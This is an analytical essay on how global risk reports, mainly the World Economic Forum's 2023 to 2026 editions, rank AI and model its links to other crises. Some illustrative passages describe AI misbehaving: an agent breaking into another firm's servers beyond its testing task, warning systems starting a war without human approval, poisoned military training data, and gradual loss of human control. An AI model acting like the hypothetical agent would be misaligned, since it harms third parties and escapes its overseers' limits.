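# Artificial intelligence in polycrisis and global systemic risk assessments

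## Global risk, polycrisis and the roles assigned to AI

Global risk assessments are regular studies of dangers that could harm large parts of the world at once, such as war, pandemics, financial collapse and climate change. The best known probably comes from the World Economic Forum, which runs the yearly Davos meeting of business and political leaders, but United Nations bodies, insurers, governments and research institutes publish them too. Many assessments now examine how dangers worsen one another as well as how bad each would be alone. Artificial intelligence (AI) is hard to place in them because it may only worsen or speed up old dangers, such as political lies and false military alarms, but it also brings newer ones, such as a software agent that breaks into a computer nobody told it to touch. Much of the remedy lies in elections, newsrooms and command posts if AI mainly worsens existing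 problems, but more of it lies with the companies that build and run AI systems if the trouble starts inside those systems.

### Four terms and one pandemic

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2023* defines a global risk as a possible event or condition that would harm a significant share of the world's output, population or natural resources. The *Global Risks Report 2026* uses almost the same wording. The definition sets no figure for "significant" and covers lasting conditions as well as events. That breadth explains how the 2023 report could rank a cost-of-living crisis as the top risk for the next two years while describing it as already under way.

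A pandemic shows how global risk differs from the three terms people often use in its place. Before anyone falls ill, the chance of a pandemic is a global risk. Suppose one comes, and some ports and factories close. Firms that cannot get parts stop work, then their customers stop, and closures in a few places impair trade as a whole. The danger of such spread is systemic risk. Michael Lawrence of the Cascade Institute in Canada adds in *Polycrisis in the Anthropocene* (2024) that the problem may then spread to other systems.

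A polycrisis is a set of causally linked crises in several global systems that together do more harm than they would separately. Suppose a pandemic disrupts trade, and governments borrow heavily to keep hospitals and households going. Interest rates rise, and the debt becomes hard to service. Spending cuts and high prices lead to protests, and a government struggling to survive has less attention for the next wave of infection. Health, trade, public finance and politics are then all in crisis, and each makes at least one of the others worse. An existential risk, by contrast, is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The pandemic would count as one only if the disease, or the collapse that followed it, could lead to either outcome.

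Part of this happened after COVID-19. By 2022 the war in Ukraine had added a second shock to the pandemic's, and the World Economic Forum counted around 30 countries that restricted trade in food and energy to hold down prices at home, which pushed prices up elsewhere. It also cited an estimate that higher fuel prices alone led to protests in 92 countries. The pandemic did not cause the war, so a polycrisis need not grow from a single event. These crises were severe but far from an existential catastrophe.

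People who write about polycrisis disagree about when a risk, which is a possibility, becomes a crisis, which is already happening. For Lawrence, a global system is in crisis once it has left its normal state and is doing significant human harm (he and his co-authors explain this with a model of slow stresses and fast triggers). The 2025 article *Understanding polycrisis* puts the start earlier, when risk is high and usually rising and somebody must decide quickly. The Cuban missile crisis qualifies under that definition, although no nuclear exchange followed. Much of the harm that people fear from AI still lies in the future, so writers who agree about the facts can differ over whether to call the situation an AI crisis or an AI risk.

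### From Morin to Davos

Aeon's *The case for polycrisis as a keyword of our interconnected times* follows the Cascade Institute in tracing the word "polycrisis" to *Homeland Earth*, by the French complexity theorist Edgar Morin and Anne Brigitte Kern. The book appeared in English in 1999. The word stayed fairly obscure until Jean-Claude Juncker, then president of the European Commission, used it in 2016. In an interview published by the World Economic Forum (2023), the Columbia University historian Adam Tooze said that Juncker wanted a name for the experience of trying to govern Europe. Juncker was already arguing that the security threats facing Europe reinforced each other as well as happening at the same time.

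In *Chartbook #165*, an issue of his newsletter, Tooze recalls coming across the word "polycrisis" in 2017 and liking the prefix because "poly" pointed to many different troubles without naming one dominant cause. Some critics dislike it for the same reason. Lawrence cites the development critic Güney Işikara, who argues that such talk of complexity hides the real culprit, capitalism. Tooze answers that anyone who says so must explain how China, under Communist Party rule, became the most consequential driver of humanity's impact on the planet. The critics must then show that one cause explains all the troubles, though Tooze's reply does not refute them.

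In April 2022, Scott Janzwood and Thomas Homer-Dixon of the Cascade Institute published a much harsher definition, which Tooze reproduces. They defined a global polycrisis as any combination of three or more interacting systemic risks that could cause a runaway failure of natural and social systems and "irreversibly and catastrophically" degrade humanity's prospects. This is very close to a definition of existential risk. The later version that Lawrence sets out has a much lower threshold, requiring only that the crises "significantly degrade" those prospects. Janzwood and Homer-Dixon described a possible event, whereas Lawrence and his co-authors, using the lower threshold, hold that the world is in a global polycrisis now.

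The wider public mostly encountered the term "polycrisis" in its looser, newspaper sense. In October 2022 the Financial Times ran a column by Tooze (2022), *Welcome to the world of the polycrisis*, under a line saying that shocks now interact "so that the whole is worse than the sum of the parts". The World Economic Forum used nearly the same wording in its report the following January, and the Davos meeting that month made the word fashionable. Lawrence recounts that one attendee, the historian Niall Ferguson, called the idea a mirage and described the world's troubles as "just history happening".

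When the term "polycrisis" became popular at Davos, the World Economic Forum's own chapter on it had very little to do with AI. The chapter concerned shortages of food, water, metals and minerals by 2030, and none of the ten risks in its diagram was technological. The report's summary listed AI among technologies that could spread false information and disrupt jobs, but could also ease problems in health, food and climate for countries able to afford them.

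### Surveys, causal models and scenarios

These assessments use three main methods. The simplest is the perception survey, a poll of selected respondents about which risks they think matter. For its 2023 report, the World Economic Forum polled over 1,200 experts from universities, business, government, international bodies and civil society in September and October 2022, and asked them to estimate the likely impact of 32 risks over one, two and ten years. For the 2026 edition, it polled over 1,300 in August and September 2025.

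Such a poll is good evidence of what well-placed people worry about and, when repeated, of how their worries change, but it is poor evidence of how likely any risk is. The answers also depend on who gives them. In the 2023 report, business respondents ranked widespread cybercrime among their top four risks for the next two years, while government respondents ranked it ninth. Business respondents may see more of the attacks, or they may only see more of the financial costs, and it is impossible to tell which from the ranking.

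A causal model is more ambitious. It connects the elements of a crisis with arrows, each of which represents a claim that one thing causes or worsens another. Lawrence describes diagrams in which effects run forward in time, like dominoes, and others in which they loop back to their own causes. An advantage is that sceptics can check each arrow separately, but a long chain is correct only if every arrow in it is. If three arrows each have an independent 70 per cent chance of being correct, the whole chain has about a 34 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7).

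Lawrence acknowledges that some causal links in his group's diagrams are better supported than others. He regards the causes of the COVID-19 pandemic as well established in the scientific literature, but calls the path from extreme weather through mass migration to violent conflict more speculative. The diagrams also include only effects that reinforce one another, not effects that dampen, so they cannot show whether the economist Noah Smith, whom Lawrence cites, is right to object that the world economy has buffers that soften shocks and help to solve several problems together.

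The World Economic Forum produces a common diagram of global risks by asking survey respondents what might follow from each risk and drawing their answers as a network. The links show what respondents believe about causes. Although the diagram looks like a causal model, nobody has to supply a mechanism for any link.

In an expert scenario, specialists pick a few uncertain drivers and work out what the world might look like if each went one way or the other. For its resource chapter, the World Economic Forum combined two drivers, the speed of climate action and the degree of economic cooperation between states, to get four futures for 2030. Slow action and confrontation led to famine and wars over resources. Fast action and cooperation led to a much better world, though one still short of water and critical minerals. Scenarios are useful for finding problems like these shortages, which persist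 even when the main drivers go well. But the Forum presented its four futures as illustrative and attached no probabilities to them, and the choice of drivers determines much of the result in advance. The exercise was unlikely to find AI important because neither driver concerned it, while including AI as a driver would have made that finding almost inevitable.

Agreement between methods can also mislead. The Forum's staff combine the survey with workshops and interviews in a single report, so when a risk ranks high in the survey and then features in the discussion, the two results are not independent.

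### Taking AI out of the story

The claims that different assessments make about AI are easier to compare if we ask what would happen to each harm without AI, with everything else unchanged. If the harm would still occur but be smaller or less likely, AI is an amplifier. If it would still occur but arrive or spread later, leaving people more time to respond, AI is an accelerant. If it would not occur, and it began with the AI system, AI is an independent threat. These are working definitions, since real cases do not always fit one of them and the assessments use such terms loosely.

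A deepfake is a realistic recording, made with AI, of something that never happened. For example, one might show a candidate confessing to a crime and circulate just before an election. Without AI, the candidate's enemies could still hire an impersonator or doctor a real tape, but fewer people could do this and the result would probably be less convincing. AI is therefore an amplifier of the harm. It is also an accelerant if the forger has the idea three days before the vote, and the old methods take two weeks while the AI tool takes ten minutes. Without AI, that fake would arrive after the polls had closed, so the harm to the election would not occur at all. Even so, AI is not an independent threat in this case, because the harm began with a person who wanted to deceive voters. An analyst who classified AI only as an amplifier or only as an accelerant would miss part of its effect.

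A military warning error is harder to classify. Suppose an AI system that reads radar and satellite data mistakes a harmless event for a missile launch and alerts commanders. Warning systems could raise false alarms before they used AI, so AI's role depends on what would do the job without it. If an older system would raise fewer false alarms, AI is an amplifier. If the error rate is the same but the AI passes its warning up the chain in seconds, where officers used to spend several minutes checking, AI is an accelerant, and the lost minutes may be the most dangerous part. AI is arguably an independent threat if no human analyst or older system would make that kind of mistake. The AI might also make fewer errors than whatever it replaced, in which case none of the three roles fits and removing it would increase the danger.

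In the third case, which looks the clearest, a company tells an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, to test the company's own software for weaknesses. The agent breaks into another firm's servers because something there would help it finish. No person ordered or wanted the break-in. Without the agent there would have been no intruder, so AI is an independent threat. But if criminals had already found the same way in and would have used it a month later, AI's role depends on how one describes the harm. If the harm is "this agent exceeded its instructions", it still would not have happened without AI. If the harm is "this firm suffered a break-in", it would have happened anyway, only later, and AI is an accelerant. The harm therefore has to be described before AI's role can be classified.

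The roles do not indicate the size of a risk. An AI agent that deletes the wrong folder is a small independent threat, while an amplifier that made nuclear war more likely could matter far more. An independent threat can also originate within society. Lawrence criticizes writers on existential risk for often treating superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people) as though it came from outside the world's systems, like an asteroid. Companies and governments build AI for profit and to compete with rivals, and a causal map can include those motives. How much this changes the case for existential risk is a separate dispute.

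The published assessments use this vocabulary much less carefully. In its 2023 report, the World Economic Forum warned that continuing crises would "accelerate" other risks, which could mean that the harm comes sooner or that there is more of it. It used "multiplier" for both harmful and helpful effects, calling resource shortages a "multiplier" of wider dangers and saying that resilience has a "multiplier effect" on preparedness. For 2026, it named "technological acceleration" as a structural force, separate from its list of 33 risks, and described it as able to produce new and unpredictable global risks quickly. The name suggests an accelerant, but the description could equally fit a source of independent threats.

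## The World Economic Forum survey: how AI's rank is produced and how it moved

The World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) ranks AI 30th of 33 risks over the next two years and fifth over the next ten, the largest rise of any risk on the list between the two horizons. Both ranks come from the Global Risks Perception Survey. How much they mean depends on who answers the survey and how the Forum turns the answers into a ranking.

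### Who answers, and about what

The Forum recruits respondents from its own network. For the 2026 edition, it received 1,564 responses in August and September 2025 and kept 1,302. It removed duplicates using browser cookies and internet addresses, and required respondents to answer at least one question that was not about themselves and spend at least two minutes on the survey. These requirements are lenient, since someone could rate every risk over both horizons, 66 ratings in all, at under two seconds each and still pass the time check, though presumably most people took longer.

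Every respondent counts equally, so business, with 495 respondents, has about four times the weight of government, with 124. About 56 per cent of respondents lived in Europe or North America, and about 52 per cent were 50 or older. Because respondents come from a network rather than a random sample, the usual margins of error do not strictly apply.

The Forum also writes the list of risks, which in 2026 has nine economic, eight societal, six environmental, six technological and four geopolitical items. AI appears as "adverse outcomes of AI technologies", which the Forum defines as any negative consequence of advances in AI, intended or not, for people, businesses, ecosystems or economies. This definition is broad and would cover both a lost job and a war that began with a software error.

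Many of the same harms also fit other items on the list. False information, cyber insecurity and armed conflict are separate items, and the definition of the unemployment item includes workers displaced by automation. Someone who fears deepfakes could therefore give a high score to AI, to false information or to both, and the definitions contain no rule for choosing between them.

### From a seven-point scale to a rank

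For each risk, the Forum asks respondents to "estimate the likely impact (severity)" on a scale from 1 (low) to 7 (high), once for the next two years and once for the next ten. They are supposed to consider effects on populations, the economy and environmental resources worldwide. In the 2026 edition, 1,105 people scored at least one risk over at least one horizon. The Forum then calculates each risk's severity score as a simple average and ranks the risks from highest to lowest.

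The phrase "likely impact" leaves respondents to decide how to account for probability. Someone who thinks a catastrophic AI accident has a one in a hundred chance of happening within ten years might enter a 7 because the damage would be enormous, or a 2 because the accident probably won't happen. The severity question has no separate rating for likelihood, so when two respondents give different scores, readers can't tell whether they disagree about AI or interpreted the question differently.

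AI's average score was 3.50 for the two-year horizon and 5.28 for the ten-year horizon, on either side of the scale's midpoint of 4. These averages don't show how widely the answers varied. At each horizon, respondents used every point on the scale, and no more than 28 per cent chose any one point.

Sorting the averages into ranks then discards the size of the gaps between them. Geoeconomic confrontation (the use of tariffs, sanctions and similar tools against rivals) ranked 19th over ten years with a score of 4.57. AI ranked 14 places higher but scored only 0.71 points more, or about 0.05 points per place. If one respondent in 20 had rated a risk one point higher, its average would have risen by 0.05, which is typically enough to move it up one place in that part of the table.

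Respondents expected almost every risk to worsen over the longer horizon, and geoeconomic confrontation was the only one whose score they expected to improve. AI rose 25 places, from 30th to fifth, the largest climb of any risk. Its score rose by 1.78 points, a large increase, but the Forum reports that biodiversity loss and ecosystem collapse had the sharpest worsening in score. That risk rose 24 places, from 26th to second. The number of places a risk gains depends partly on how close together the other risks' scores are.

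### AI's place in four editions

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2023* grouped AI with biotechnology, brain-computer interfaces, geoengineering, quantum computing and the metaverse under "adverse outcomes of frontier technologies". This item ranked last of 32 risks over two years, but above the bottom six over ten years. BRINK's *Longer-Term Risks Dominated by Technological and Environmental Concerns* reported that its severity rose by 35.9 per cent from the two-year to the ten-year horizon, the largest increase of any risk. The equivalent increase for AI alone in 2026 was about 51 per cent (from 3.50 to 5.28).

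The World Economic Forum's *Global risks in 2026 and over the past 5 years* (2026) looks back over recent editions. New technology was already a long-term concern in the 2022 edition, where "adverse tech advances" ranked eighth over ten years and was the only technological risk in the top ten. By 2026 the long-term top ten included three technological risks: false information, AI and cyber insecurity.

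The World Economic Forum split AI from the other frontier technologies in *The Global Risks Report 2024* (2024). AI's rank barely moved in *The Global Risks Report 2025* (2025) and the 2026 edition.

| Edition | Respondents | Item that included AI | Severity over two years | Severity over ten years | Crisis of the coming year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Over 1,200 | Frontier technologies | 32nd of 32 | In the top 26 | Not in the top five (different question) |
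| 2024 | 1,490 | AI | 29th of 34 | 6th | "AI-generated misinformation and disinformation" 2nd of 20 (different question) |
| 2025 | Over 900 | AI | 31st of 33 | 6th | 13th of 33 |
| 2026 | 1,302 | AI | 30th of 33 | 5th | 8th of 33 |

After the split, AI ranked sixth over ten years in the 2024 edition, while the remaining frontier technologies ranked 24th. Over two years, the remaining technologies ranked last in 2024, 2025 and 2026, as the combined item had in 2023. The ranks alone are not enough to tell whether AI was already a top-ten concern before the split, because ChatGPT was released between the two surveys. The Forum finished collecting answers for the 2023 edition on 5 October 2022, eight weeks before OpenAI released the chatbot, which brought AI to a mass public. By the next survey, respondents had seen a year of news about AI and also had a new item to rate.

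The later changes in AI's rank are small enough to trace to individual risks. In the 2026 edition, AI rose from sixth to fifth in the ten-year ranking because natural resource shortages fell from fourth to sixth, which moved false information and AI up one place each. It has come directly behind false information in that ranking in all three editions since AI became a separate item in the survey. Its latest rise is therefore not evidence that respondents consider AI more dangerous than they did a year earlier. They may, but AI would also have risen if its score had stayed the same and the score for shortages had dropped far enough.

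In the Forum's ranking of risks over the next two years, AI fell from 29th in the 2024 edition to 31st in the 2025 edition, partly because the list of risks changed. The Forum added inequality and online harms, which both ranked above AI, and stopped separately listing technological power concentration, which had also ranked above it. These changes lowered AI by one place. It fell another place because the item on biological, chemical and nuclear hazards overtook it. In the 2026 edition, AI rose to 30th because the item on declining health and well-being fell below it.

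The mix of respondents also changed. People aged 50 or older made up about 42 per cent of respondents in the 2025 edition and about 52 per cent in the 2026 edition. The private sector's share fell from 48 per cent in the 2024 edition to 38 per cent in 2026. These changes may explain some of the movement in any risk's rank, because the Forum does not reweight the answers to keep each group's share constant.

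### Thirtieth and eighth in the same survey

The Forum also asks respondents which single risk is most likely to cause a material global crisis in the coming year. In the 2026 edition, 4 per cent chose AI, which put it eighth. AI ranked 30th over the two-year horizon, which includes the coming year, so the answers seem inconsistent at first sight.

AI's severity score and its share of the one-year vote can both be right because the Forum counts the answers to the two questions differently. The severity score averages all respondents' ratings of AI, including those of people who hardly worry about it. The one-year question gives each respondent one vote, so AI's share depends only on how many put it above the other 32 risks. If four respondents in a hundred choose AI on the one-year question and give it a severity of 7, while the other 96 give it 3.35 on average, the overall average is 3.50,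 which is AI's actual score, and AI still gets 4 per cent of the vote.

Pollution shows the reverse pattern, ranking ninth for severity over two years but 24th in the one-year question. Many respondents evidently think pollution is fairly serious, but very few expect it to be the crisis of the year. Online harms, such as abuse and bullying, ranked 12th for severity and 32nd in the one-year question.

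Only about 52 of the 1,302 respondents, or 4 per cent, chose AI, which was enough for eighth place. Geoeconomic confrontation had 18 per cent and armed conflict between or within states had 14 per cent, after which the shares fell quickly. The tenth-placed risk had 3 per cent, and most of the 23 below it had 1 per cent or less. If half of the respondents who chose AI had chosen something else, it would have dropped out of the top ten.

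Still, AI's rank changed most on the one-year question, rising from 13th in the 2025 edition to eighth in the 2026 edition. The Forum asked the question in the same form both times. The tenth-placed risk in the 2025 edition had a 2 per cent share, so AI's share was no larger than that, allowing for rounding, and at least roughly doubled the following year. This is better evidence of growing concern than the one-place rises in the severity tables, although it rests on the answers of a few dozen people and the group of respondents differed each year.

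Earlier editions used different questions, so their results do not extend this series. For 2023, the Forum asked about crises already under way, and the leading answers were energy, the cost of living, inflation, food and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. For 2024, respondents could choose up to five from a separate list of 20 possible crises. "AI-generated misinformation and disinformation" came second with 53 per cent, behind extreme weather with 66 per cent. The drop from 53 per cent in the 2024 edition to 4 per cent in the 2026 edition does not show that concern collapsed, because both the number of choices allowed and the harm listed had changed.

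The Forum suggests that AI's two-year rank is low in the 2026 edition because respondents see its harms as still relatively distant, or as part of more immediate risks such as armed conflict and false information. This is an interpretation of the scores. Respondents could use a text box to explain their choice of the year's most likely crisis, but the Forum describes no such box for the severity ratings.

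Of the two reasons, distance is easier to support. AI's score is much higher over ten years than over two, and the same survey found a similar pattern for technological risks overall. 32 per cent of respondents expected a calm or stable two years, but only 18 per cent expected a calm or stable decade. Those who named AI as the most likely crisis of 2026 clearly did not think it distant, but they were too few to affect the average much.

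The 2024 edition gives some support to the other reason, that respondents count AI's harms under different headings. In that survey, respondents ranked "AI-generated misinformation and disinformation" second among the year's likely crises. For severity over two years, they ranked false information first and AI itself 29th. They seem to have worried about AI much more when the Forum attached it to a particular harm. But the list of 20 crises had no other item for false information, so people worried about false information from any source had to choose the AI item, and some of the 53 per cent who chose it may have cared little about AI's part.

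This second reason also cannot explain the climb from 30th to fifth by itself. False information ranks above AI over both two and ten years, and respondents who count AI-made forgeries under it could do so at both horizons, which would lower AI's score at both. For AI to rise so far between them, respondents must expect its harms to grow, or expect it to do things later that no other item covers. I think distance in time explains most of the gap, while the overlap between headings helps explain why the two-year score is so low.

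If respondents do divide the harms in this way, AI's rank understates its role as an amplifier. Some of their worry about AI would be counted under false information, which ranked second over two years in the 2026 edition, or cyber insecurity, which ranked sixth. The survey provides no way to work out how much, and the Forum's network map, drawn from the answers of 934 people, does not divide up the severity scores either.

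Despite AI's low rank in the 2025 edition, the Forum's editors described technological risks as "still 'under the radar'" and warned against complacency about AI, given how fast the technology was changing and spreading. They may have been right, but this was their own judgement and went against that of the people they had surveyed. A report's AI rank and its warnings about AI can therefore reflect different opinions.

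### Business leaders and their own countries

The Forum runs a second poll, the Executive Opinion Survey, which asks business leaders about their own countries. For the 2026 edition, it reached over 11,000 of them in 116 economies between March and June 2025. Each executive chose five risks from a list of 34 as the most likely to pose the biggest threat to their country over the next two years. The Forum then ranked the risks in each country by how many executives chose them.

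AI ranked first in Germany, Kuwait and Viet Nam, ahead of an economic downturn in Germany and disrupted supply chains in Viet Nam. It was in the top five in 20 of the 116 economies, including Ghana and Saudi Arabia (second) and the United States (fourth). These rankings make AI look much more urgent than its 30th place over the same two-year horizon in the main survey. But AI missed the top five in the other 96 economies, including France, India, Japan and the United Kingdom.

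The polls' results differ partly because the answers are counted differently. In the executive survey, as in the one-year question, a risk can rank high if many people put it near the top of their list, even if everyone else thinks it trivial. The executive survey also concerns harm to one country, and AI might threaten a country's main employers without doing much damage worldwide. Executives may also know more than the main survey's respondents about how AI is affecting their own industries, or they may only hear more talk about it.

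The high ranks cluster in some regions. AI ranked fourth on average in South-East Asia and was in the top five in Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines and Thailand. In the Gulf, it ranked first in Kuwait and second or third in Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Oman. This agreement between neighbouring countries makes it less likely that the results are only noise, which would otherwise be a serious worry because the survey averaged about 95 executives per economy.

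Germany's first place for AI is harder to interpret. Of its nine neighbours, only Belgium had AI in its top five, in fifth place. The Forum lists the survey company Dynata as its partner for both countries and for ten other economies. AI made the top five in five of Dynata's 12 economies and in 15 of the other 104. The higher share could be because many of Dynata's economies are rich and quick to adopt new technology, or because of how such a company recruits executives. A first place based on perhaps a hundred people is a reason to ask German businesses what they have in mind, but it does not establish that AI threatens Germany more than Austria or France.

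## The World Economic Forum's account of how AI interacts with other risks

AI's rank gives little idea of what people expect AI to do, but two other parts of the World Economic Forum's 2026 report cover this. One is a map of links between risks, based on survey answers. The other is a chapter in which the Forum argues that AI could set off several chains of harm. Both connect AI with lost jobs and false information, but only the chapter connects it with war and the environment.

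### How the Forum draws the map

The World Economic Forum showed each respondent ten random risks from its list of 33. For each one, the respondent could pick up to five risks that it was likely to trigger. The Forum counted the answers of the 934 people who made at least one link and left out any link that fewer than 25 per cent of respondents had named. It used the same question and cutoff for its 2024 and 2025 editions.

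If everyone finished, each risk was put to about 283 people on average (934 × 10/33). The 25 per cent presumably refers to those people, in which case about 71 of them had to name a link for it to appear. This threshold is not very high, since someone who picked five of the other 32 risks at random would choose any particular one about 16 per cent of the time.

The limit of five choices matters more for a broad item like AI than for a narrow one. Suppose a respondent thinks AI will worsen false information, cyberattacks, unemployment, inequality, polarization and war. She has to drop one, and if she drops war, her answer on that link is the same as that of someone who thinks AI has no bearing on war. A missing line means only that too few respondents put that link among their five.

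The thickness of a line depends on how many people named the link, not on how severe they expected the effect to be. The line would be thick if everyone expected AI to make cybercrime slightly worse, but there would be no line if one in five expected AI to start a nuclear war. The question also doesn't cover how soon a consequence would follow, or whether AI might reduce some risks.

The Forum asked respondents only about pairs of risks. A longer chain on its map, such as the one from AI to unemployment to inequality to polarization, could therefore combine links named by three groups of people, none of whom believes in the whole chain. To name all three links, a respondent would have needed AI, unemployment and inequality among her ten risks, and only about 20 of the 934 respondents would have had that combination.

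Inequality was the most interconnected risk on the Forum's map for the second year running. The Forum measures this by adding up links in both directions, so a risk that many others cause could rank first even if it caused very little itself. The Forum therefore reads too much into the result when it says it reflects inequality's role as a "transmission mechanism" between job losses and polarization.

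### AI's own links

The Forum also published AI's part of the map separately. It includes 13 other risks:

- false information, cyber insecurity, online harms, censorship and surveillance, and the harms of other frontier technologies
- unemployment, inequality, polarization and the erosion of human rights
- crime, disrupted supply chains and disrupted critical infrastructure
- geoeconomic confrontation

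The Forum names false information and cyber insecurity among the risks most closely associated with AI. Some of the other associated risks on the map could be causes of AI's harms, consequences of them, or both. Geoeconomic confrontation is a plausible cause, since governments that restrict each other's access to technology may be less willing to slow their own AI companies.

The Forum's map of risks connected to AI includes none of the six environmental risks. It also omits armed conflict, violence within countries, biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, economic downturn, and declining health. Yet the Forum's chapter on AI discusses nearly all of these, including accidental war, engineered pathogens, a recession that follows mass job losses, and the air pollution and water use of data centres.

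The limit of five choices may explain some of the gap. Another reason is that the chapter also draws on the views of over 160 experts. They may see routes from AI to war that most respondents don't think of, or they may overrate the routes they study, and the map isn't enough to tell which.

One of the Forum's explanations for AI's low two-year rank is that respondents treat its harms as part of more immediate risks, such as armed conflict and false information. The lack of a link between AI and armed conflict weakens this explanation. If many respondents saw AI mainly as a part of armed conflict, a quarter of respondents would probably have named conflict among its consequences. The explanation fits false information much better than it fits armed conflict.

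### From lost jobs to polarized societies

The chapter, *AI at large*, is an argument about what could happen over the next decade. According to its preface, the 2026 report examines worst cases and does not make predictions. The World Economic Forum assigns no probabilities to the harms in the chapter. The table sorts the main harms by AI's role and compares them with the map and with the AI chapter of the 2024 edition.

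| Harm in the 2026 chapter | AI's role | On AI's 2026 map | In the 2024 AI chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job loss, inequality and polarization | Amplifier, perhaps also accelerant | Yes | Mostly in another chapter |
| Loss of purpose, depression and loneliness | Amplifier | No | No |
| False information | Amplifier | Yes | Mostly in another chapter |
| Air pollution and water shortages | Amplifier | No | No |
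| War that starts with a technical error | Accelerant or independent threat | No | Yes |
| Biological weapons in the hands of small groups | Amplifier | No | Yes |
| Loss of human control | Independent threat | Not a separate item | Briefly |

The Forum's longest argument is about jobs. The Forum supposes that competition between countries discourages governments from intervening, so firms use AI to replace workers rather than help them. In this scenario, new kinds of work appear more slowly than old jobs disappear.

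Inequality then grows, because highly skilled workers and the owners of capital take most of the gains while everyone else competes for fewer and worse-paid jobs. The Forum calls the result a "K-shaped" economy, in which some people's fortunes rise and others' fall, like the arms of the letter.

Polarization comes next, especially once managers and professionals lose their jobs, because they have more political influence and expect more security. The Forum imagines a "white-collar rust belt" of cities that used to depend on office work and whose residents are angry. It adds that long-term unemployed graduates could turn to extremism, and cites *Engineers of Jihad*, a 2016 book by Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog.

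The harm can then compound. People who lose income spend less, which could cause a recession. Tax revenue falls while public debt remains expensive, so governments have less money for retraining and benefits just when more people need them. A divided legislature may not agree on how to spend what is left.

The rest of the argument depends on large job losses, and the Forum's evidence for those is mixed. One estimate it cites is that employers worldwide will create 170 million jobs and cut 92 million by 2030, a net gain of 78 million. Another, from a 2025 Axios article, is that AI will eliminate up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs in the United States within five years and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent. The Forum's 2024 edition cited an estimate of 69 million jobs created and 83 million lost over five years, in a discussion of both AI and the shift to clean energy.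 The expected net effect therefore went from a loss of 14 million jobs to a gain of 78 million in two editions, though the two estimates may not cover the same causes.

The Forum's argument could still hold if there were a net gain in jobs. A new nursing job in another country does little to help a laid-off accountant, and polarization could grow if many people in the same places lost work. But in that case the Forum would need evidence about who loses work and where, which global totals don't provide.

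The Forum says that AI differs from earlier technologies because its failures could cascade from jobs into households, communities and politics. Its own comparison to a rust belt weakens this claim, because when the original Rust Belt in the United States lost much of its manufacturing, the damage also spread from factories to towns and elections. Speed is a more plausible difference. The Forum suggests that if AI approaches general intelligence, societies might have months to adapt their schools, training and benefits, where they used to have years. AI would then speed up other risks as well as amplify them, but it would still not be an independent threat, because employers would decide whether to cut the jobs.

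### Income without purpose

Governments might replace lost wages with a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. The Forum regards this as a best case for the unemployed but doubts it would replace the identity and sense of contribution people get from work. It fears a "lost generation" of young people who feel they have no role in society.

It has better evidence for this step than for most. It cites a 2025 review by Sterud and colleagues of studies that followed people over time, which associates unemployment with a low-to-moderate increase in the risk of depression, anxiety and distress, even in countries with welfare states. Finding work again reduces the risk. But ordinary unemployment happens while most other people still have jobs. If millions were out of work together, unemployment might be less distressing because it carried less shame, or more distressing because people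 had little hope of finding another job.

The Forum also describes risks that don't depend on unemployment. It warns that AI companions could leave people lonelier, and that people who rely on AI as a "second brain" could lose some of their ability to think critically. It expects forged recordings to become so common that politicians can dismiss real scandals as fakes. Loneliness, poor reasoning and political lying all existed before AI, so AI amplifies them.

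### Wars that nobody chose

The Forum describes several ways military AI could fail. A system might mistake a harmless object for a threat because its data were biased or the situation was unlike anything in its training. An enemy might also corrupt the training data.

The Forum gives separate examples of dangers that would remain even with a person in charge. Someone could use AI to forge an order from a head of government or footage of a battle. Officers under pressure might trust a system's advice too much, or notice only the parts that confirm what they already believe.

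In the most serious example, an automated warning system misreads a missile test, and an adversary's AI system takes defensive measures before leaders on either side can talk. A technical error starts a war in seconds, whereas such a crisis used to take hours or days. AI is certainly an accelerant, and it is arguably an independent threat as well if the two systems trigger each other when neither government wanted to fight.

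This example requires at least one government to have let its systems respond without human approval. The Forum says countries are starting to use AI to manage nuclear stockpiles and in some parts of nuclear command and communications. This is far short of letting AI launch a weapon. In the 2024 edition, the Forum noted that governments had indicated they would keep human control over nuclear weapons. The danger therefore depends partly on whether they do so when they fear a rival will move faster. The Forum thinks this fear is already leading the major powers to deploy military AI quickly and with too little testing.

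Small groups pose a different threat because they intend harm from the start. The Forum argues that AI could help such groups design biological weapons or attack infrastructure, which once took the resources of a major power. It also suggests that militaries could use autonomous technology to avoid responsibility for their actions in war and shift it onto loosely allied groups, until it became hard to tell who was fighting whom.

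### Losing control gradually

The Forum calls a loss of control to AI systems the "ultimate threat to societies", but it covers this threat in just two paragraphs at the end of the discussion of purpose and leaves it out of the three-point summary at the start of the chapter.

In most of the Forum's argument, people gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and government as AI agents, robots and automated infrastructure take over more of their tasks. This requires no sudden leap in AI's abilities. The Forum cites *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, in support. The Forum doesn't explain why people couldn't take the tasks back if they disliked the results, so it is hard to see why the loss would last.

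The paper's subtitle refers to "systemic existential risks", but the word "existential" does not appear in the text of the Forum's 2026 chapter. In its 2024 chapter, the Forum warned that putting AI into nuclear weapons could have "potentially existential consequences".

The Forum also describes a quicker route, by which AI would accelerate its own dangers. AI companies are using AI agents to help develop new ones, and the more they do this, the greater the risk that they stop understanding how their systems work. Progress might also speed up and leave regulators even further behind.

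Loss of control to AI is the chapter's clearest independent threat because it cannot happen without AI, although it begins with organisations that choose to hand over work. The Forum's map draws lines only between different items on its list, so it can show AI as a cause or consequence of other risks, which suits AI's role as an amplifier. It cannot show a loss of control, which would count as one of the "adverse outcomes of AI technologies", or any other harm that stays within the AI item.

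### What changed after 2024

In its 2024 chapter, *AI in charge*, the World Economic Forum was more concerned with who controls AI. It said a few companies dominated nearly every stage of the supply chain. Nvidia had 95 per cent of the market for graphics chips suited to machine learning, the Dutch firm ASML reportedly had 90 per cent of the market for the machines that print circuits onto chips, and Amazon and Microsoft together provided more than half of cloud computing.

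The Forum warned that if banks and public agencies all relied on the same few AI models or on one cloud provider, a weakness in one of them could paralyse critical infrastructure in many places at once. It also warned that dominant companies could shape the rules meant to restrain them, and that national security concerns could limit those rules further. Even a licensing system for powerful models might help existing companies by keeping out new ones.

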